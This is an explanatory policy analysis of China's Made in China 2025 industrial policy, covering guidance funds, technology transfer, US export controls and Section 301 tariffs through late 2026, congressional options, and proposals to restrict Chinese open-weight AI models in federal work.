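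A fund's target size is a poor guide to its spending. Wei and colleagues found 1,849 guidance funds by 2021, of which only 26% had reached their target size and only 34% had made any investment. More recently, DiPippo and colleagues put the number of funds at more than 2,100 by 2024, with commitments of over 13 trillion yuan by 2025, about half of it invested.

Wei and colleagues trace the shortfall partly to a lack of good partners. The best venture capital firms can raise money elsewhere and dislike the conditions that local governments set. Good companies are also scarce outside the rich coastal provinces. An investment executive told them that almost every province has a biomedicine fund, but only a few cities have a developed industry. Politics adds to the problem because local leaders announce large funds to impress their superiors and move on after a few years, and their successors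 prefer to start their own.

### Whether the money works

Guidance funds were meant to draw private money into risky young companies. Luong and colleagues cite one Chinese count that found only about a quarter of the funds' investments went to firms at the seed or start-up stage. Boullenois, Black and Caruso report in *China's Next-Generation Industrial Policy* (2026) that state-led money rose from 65% of the capital in Chinese private equity and venture funds in 2019 to 81% in 2025. They think public capital crowded out private investors, and that this partly explains why investment remains well below its 2021 peak.

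Firm-level research on subsidies more generally has found mixed results. A 2024 study from the Centre for Economic Policy Research, as summarised by Boullenois and colleagues, found that MIC2025 channelled subsidies into research at the firms it targeted, but without substantial gains in productivity or profit. Another 2024 study, cited by DiPippo and colleagues, found that guidance funds in the new energy vehicle industry made finance easier to get and raised innovation output. These results are compatible, because a company can spend more on research and file more patents without becoming more efficient, at least for some years.

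The stagnation of productivity growth across the Chinese economy, which Rhodium emphasises, is weaker evidence because it also covers property, services and everything else outside MIC2025. Rhodium's data on grants are more relevant to the plan. Average government grants to listed companies rose by 80% between 2015 and 2023, but Boullenois and colleagues found that firms outside the plan's sectors gained at least as much as those inside. If the state did not concentrate its grants on the chosen industries, grants can explain only part of those industries' success. Tax breaks matched the plan's priorities more closely.

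Beijing seems to accept much of the criticism of the funds. New rules from January 2026 set out where the funds may invest, steer them towards early-stage technology and introduce yearly evaluations. DiPippo and colleagues think it is too early to know whether the money is now better spent, and note that officials carried out earlier reforms unevenly.

The other main finding of the 2019 OECD study that Sutter once cited was, in her summary, that Chinese chip firms "overwhelmingly benefitted" from government equity injections on below-market terms, compared with other firms worldwide. This is evidence that the support was large, but it doesn't show that the money was well spent. Even if much of it is wasted, the support can hurt foreign competitors, because a chipmaker whose owner does not demand a normal return can keep building factories and cutting prices through losses that would stop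 a private rival.

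## Effects on US firms and the choices before Congress

Foreign companies often gain from China's industrial plans before they lose by them, because a country building an aircraft or chip industry has to buy parts and machines from foreign suppliers. Separate remarks in the June 2026 version of Sutter's Congressional Research Service analysis together describe how this happens. A company first sells to China. It then moves some research and advanced production there to keep its access or to qualify for MIC2025 preferences, and it may separate its Chinese business from its global headquarters. Once Chinese products are viable, the Chinese government restricts the market further.

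### Aircraft parts, medical devices and chip machines

Her aerospace example is the C919, a single-aisle jet that the state-owned company COMAC builds to compete with Boeing and Airbus. Suppliers to Boeing and Airbus formed partnerships with Chinese state firms and transferred technology to them. According to Blaugher and colleagues, one of these partnerships is AVIAGE Systems, which General Electric and the Chinese state aerospace group AVIC formed in 2011. It supplied the C919's avionics, the electronics for navigation and flight control.

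The US government approved at least some of these transfers. In the House Select Committee on China's *Investigation Details How Western Government Policy Enabled China's Rise in the Skies* (2026), Chairman John Moolenaar reported that Honeywell, GE Aerospace and Collins had repeatedly obtained licences for controlled technology in Chinese commercial aircraft programmes, including some for transfers involving military end users. He described the companies' commercial arrangements as lawful.

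COMAC delivered 13 C919 jets in 2024, enough to meet 7% of Chinese demand, and the Chinese engine meant for the C919 is still in trials. China therefore still needs foreign aircraft and parts.

Chinese procurement rules set fixed prices for drugs and medical devices. Sutter writes that the resulting pressure on foreign suppliers' costs has encouraged companies to produce in China. Fixed prices do not necessarily discriminate against foreign suppliers, because they can apply to Chinese producers too. She does not say whether foreign suppliers fared worse under the rules.

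Her third example is American chipmaking equipment. Sutter put the growth in US exports of this equipment to China since 2014 at threefold in the 2020 briefing, nearly fivefold in the 2022, 2023 and 2024 versions, and nearly fourfold in 2026. She gives more useful annual figures in a footnote to a longer Congressional Research Service report, *U.S. Export Controls and China* (R48642, 2025). Exports rose from $1.4 billion in 2014 to $6.8 billion in 2021, then fell to $5.1 billion in 2022, $4.4 billion in 2023 and $4.2 billion in 2024.

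"Nearly fivefold" therefore describes the 2021 peak. It was out of date by December 2024, because exports in 2023 were only about three times the 2014 level. "Nearly fourfold" may describe the same peak but count only the increase, since $5.4 billion is almost four times the starting figure, or it may reflect a recovery in 2025. No version of the briefing mentions that exports fell by 38% between 2021 and 2024, while Washington tightened its controls. The figures also exclude American sales through third markets.

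None of the three examples shows the whole sequence. China still buys foreign jets and chip machines, and the US government imposed the main new limits on the machines. Two better examples are the Brazilian regional jets that Chinese airlines stopped buying and the high-speed trains whose foreign makers trained their own competitor. Foreign firms can also lose the market without restrictions. In the December 2024 version from the Congressional Research Service, Sutter wrote that some were struggling in China as local firms took the lead in electric vehicles and information technology. She does not estimate what US companies have earned or lost at any stage.

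### The argument about leverage

In August 2020 Sutter ended the Congressional Research Service briefing with an argument about what the United States could do with its technological lead. It has four steps:

1. China still depends on US technology, intellectual property and expertise.
2. This gives the United States leverage, and a choice about whether to counter China's industrial policies or advance them.
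3. Some technology cooperation is commercially important to US companies now.
4. The same transfers could make US firms less competitive over time, in the view of "many experts".

Sutter concluded that Congress might examine the benefits and risks of technology ties over a longer period. The argument does not explain why a company would sell technology that will later damage it, but competition is one likely reason. A supplier that refuses an order may lose it to a rival, so each has a reason to sell even if all of them would do better by refusing. Similarly, Moolenaar's aerospace investigation found that US restrictions would hurt American companies without denying China much of the technology, because firms in allied countries would take over the business. The second step of the argument therefore holds only where other countries cannot or will not supply the same technology.

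China also has leverage. Sutter reports in R48642 that the US Commerce Department dropped its licence requirements for chip design software in July 2025, after China agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for US firms.

One objection to using the leverage at all is that tariffs raise costs for American manufacturers that buy foreign parts and materials. Brookings' *Making America great again?*, an assessment of the first year of President Trump's second term, lists these higher costs as one obstacle to moving production home. At a Yale gathering in September 2025, 62% of business leaders said they had no plans to increase US manufacturing or infrastructure investment, and most blamed uncertainty over tariffs and other policies. US manufacturing had lost about 58,000 jobs since January 2025. This evidence concerns tariffs on many countries, so it doesn't isolate the cost of those on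 China.

Export controls may also speed up the substitution they are supposed to delay, because a Chinese factory that cannot count on buying an American machine has a stronger reason to try a Chinese one. *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, concludes that the controls "clearly accelerated" a drive for self-reliance that had begun long before.

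Sutter answers this objection in R48642, writing that China's policies already seek "self-reliance" and restrict foreign firms' access as Chinese firms become more capable. If she is right, selling more chips would not persuade China to stay dependent. Events in 2025 give her some support. After Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H20, an AI chip designed for China, Chinese authorities raised security concerns about it and effectively blacklisted another Nvidia chip. Sutter also thinks China may have been pressing for better chips, which would mean it still wanted American ones.

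Sutter's reply addresses China's aim but not how fast China has pursued it. China could have wanted self-reliance since 2014 and still have pursued it faster after 2022. To settle the question, Congress would need to know whether the controls delay Chinese chipmakers more than the extra effort helps them. Sutter suggests that Congress could order a report on China's progress.

### What the United States has done

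The 2018 tariffs covered most imports from China. The Biden administration kept most of them and raised some, including those on electric vehicles and chips. China made some commitments on intellectual property and technology transfer in the "Phase One" trade deal of January 2020, but the deal left most US concerns unresolved. In the March 2023 version of her analysis, Sutter wrote that the executive branch had not sought to enforce those commitments.

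Sutter is more specific in a companion briefing, the Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 and China* (August 20, 2026). Under Article 2.3 of the deal, China agreed not to make advantages conditional on technology transfer. Since 2020 it has offered preferences to chip firms that transfer intellectual property to legally separate entities in China. Sutter thinks this may break that promise.

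Congress has also passed several laws. A 2018 law on investment screening strengthened the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases of American companies. It is part of Public Law 115-232, which Sutter miscites as "P.L. 116-801". The screening largely misses joint ventures in China, such as those for the C919, because the American company has not sold anything at home. A newer law, Title LXXXV of Public Law 119-60, limits some American investment abroad. Moolenaar wants Congress to extend the limits to China's aerospace sector.

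Two 2022 laws subsidize American industry. The CHIPS and Science Act bars companies that take its money from making chips below 28 nanometres in China for ten years. Public Law 117-169 supports electric vehicles and renewable energy. Sutter's 2026 text lists this law but doesn't mention that Congress ended its tax credits for electric car buyers in 2025. Public Law 117-336 provides for sanctions on foreign people and companies from any country that steal American trade secrets, though Sutter describes it as penalizing China for intellectual property theft.

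### Tariffs and talks up to December 2026

The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) has opened several more cases since 2024. The table shows where each one stands.

| Subject of the case | Result so far |
|---|---|
| Technology transfer and intellectual property | Tariffs since 2018 |
| Shipbuilding and shipping | Port fees from October 2025, suspended for a year in November 2025 |
| Mature-node chips | Unfair practices found in December 2025, but a 0% tariff until June 2027 |
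| China's compliance with the 2020 deal | Investigation opened in 2025 |
| Failure to ban imports made with forced labour | 12.5% tariff |
| Excess manufacturing capacity | Unfair practices found in November 2026, tariff of up to 20% proposed |

The excess-capacity case is the closest to MIC2025. On November 25, 2026, USTR (2026) determined that excess capacity in 14 economies burdens US commerce. *U.S. Proposes New Tariffs on China and 13 Other Trade Partners* (China Money Network, 2026) reports that USTR's complaints about China include long-standing industrial planning, extensive support for manufacturing and aid to state firms on noncommercial terms. The administration has a legal reason to rely on such cases, since *New Section 301 tariffs target China, EU and 12 other trade partners* (Almazora, 2026) reports that federal courts had cut down its tariff programme twice during the year.

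The proposed tariff ceiling for most Chinese goods is 20%, including the existing forced-labour duty. Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026) reports that some goods would face at most 10% and others nothing. The total on certain products could still exceed 40%, according to China Money Network, probably because the 2018 tariffs would be added. The proposed tariffs are not in effect. Requests to speak at the hearings are due by January 5, 2027.

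The 20% rate matches one in the October 2025 trade truce, so it may be less of an escalation than it looks. But the timing was awkward, because USTR made the proposal about a week after Presidents Trump and Xi met, according to The Star's *US proposes new tariffs on China a week after Trump-Xi summit* (2026). In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. additional tariffs on China, other economies* (2026), a commerce ministry spokesperson called the investigation unilateral and a breach of World Trade Organization rules. He also noted that the proposal exempts goods covered by a $30 billion reciprocal tariff reduction agreed in September, and urged Washington to implement that arrangement.

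The proposal would also put tariffs of up to 15% on the European Union and Japan. Both have industries that compete with subsidized Chinese producers, and Washington would need their help to pressure Beijing. In *USTR's Overcapacity Findings*, a CSIS commentary, Gundermann (2026) argues that the tariffs will hurt US efforts to solve global excess capacity.

In August 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD sell certain AI chips to China if the government received 15% of the proceeds. In December it announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200, again in return for payment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). Under January 2026 rules described in Gibson Dunn's *The Trump Administration’s New Tariffs on and Export Licensing Requirements* (2026), some advanced chips may go to China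 on several conditions, including that they first enter the United States and incur a 25% tariff. Charging the 25% as an import tariff may matter because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, a problem Sutter had raised about the 15% payments.

Some lawmakers want tighter limits, especially on chipmaking equipment. Business Standard's *US lawmakers push for tighter curbs on China's access to chipmaking tools* (2026) reports that the chairmen of two House committees asked for them in February. FDD's *Congress Targets Advanced Chip-Making Equipment To Stifle Chinese Progress in AI Race* (2026) describes a bill introduced in April by two senators, one from each party, and a House Republican. The bill aims to tighten equipment controls and get allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to adopt similar ones. It appears to be the bill that Sutter cites in August as giving allies 150 days to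 match US restrictions.

### The questions for Congress

Every version of Sutter's briefing ends with matters that Congress might consider, but she endorses no answers. Her wording is "may wish to explore" in 2020, "might examine" in 2023 and "may deliberate" in 2024 and 2026. The table compares the subjects.

| Subject | 2020 | 2022–23 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether US policies work | Raised | Raised | Raised | Raised |
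| Whether to treat Chinese firms differently as the state's role grows | State control mentioned as a problem | Raised | Raised | Raised |
| How technology ties affect US competitiveness | Raised | Raised | Raised | Raised |
| US leverage | Stated as a fact | Raised as a question | Part of the question on ties | Part of the question on ties |
| New international rules | Talks with Europe and Japan | New rules, no partners named | Absent | Absent |
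| Chinese investment in the US market | Absent | Absent | Absent | Raised |

Sutter came closest to giving advice in 2020, when she wrote that Congress "could press for meaningful progress" in the talks with Europe and Japan. The 2026 questions leave out cooperation with allies. This makes the briefing less useful, because the aerospace investigation and the chip equipment bill both depend on whether allies will join in.

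The new question concerns Chinese investment in sectors such as cars and biotechnology. Earlier versions mostly treated the United States as the owner of technology that China wanted. A Chinese carmaker that built a factory in America could bring technology, jobs and competition for American producers. Sutter does not explain why she added the question, but it fits her more favourable account of China's progress.

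Sutter's questions leave out what tariffs cost American buyers, a subject Morrison had covered in 2018, and such omissions can favour one side. She partly corrects this in her August 2026 briefing on chips, where she suggests that Congress could ask the US International Trade Commission how tariffs and exemptions on electronics affect efforts to move production out of China. But most of her other options in the briefing favour firmer action, such as pressing USTR to impose the delayed chip tariffs at once, and she does not include lifting any tariff as an option.

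### Chinese AI models in American products

Sutter notes that some members of Congress have sought to keep PRC firms out of federal procurement and infrastructure. Two Republican chairmen, Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino of the Homeland Security Committee, made such a proposal for AI on November 20, 2026. AI was not one of the plan's ten sectors, but the dispute over state-backed competitors is similar. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) announces the two chairmen's study of Chinese "open-weight" models, whose numerical parameters anyone can download and adapt.

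The chairmen looked at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They found that American companies choose Chinese models because the models are cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as the best American ones. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports 12 recommendations, including a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and in sensitive functions of critical infrastructure.

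Their full report, from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), compares the models to Huawei's network equipment. A House committee warned about Huawei in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying its products, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace equipment from Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese company. The chairmen also argue that leading Chinese AI developers can bear heavy losses because state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized computing support them. Sutter asks about this kind of state role but, unlike the chairmen, does not give a firm answer.

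But a contractor can download a Chinese model, rename it and build it into a product without dealing with the Chinese company, so a rule about firms would not be enough. The chairmen therefore also propose an "AI bill of materials", a record of what an AI product contains. They concede that the United States lacks a competitive open-weight alternative at the price buyers demand, and they want the country to build one. Until it does, a ban would probably raise costs for the contractors it covers.
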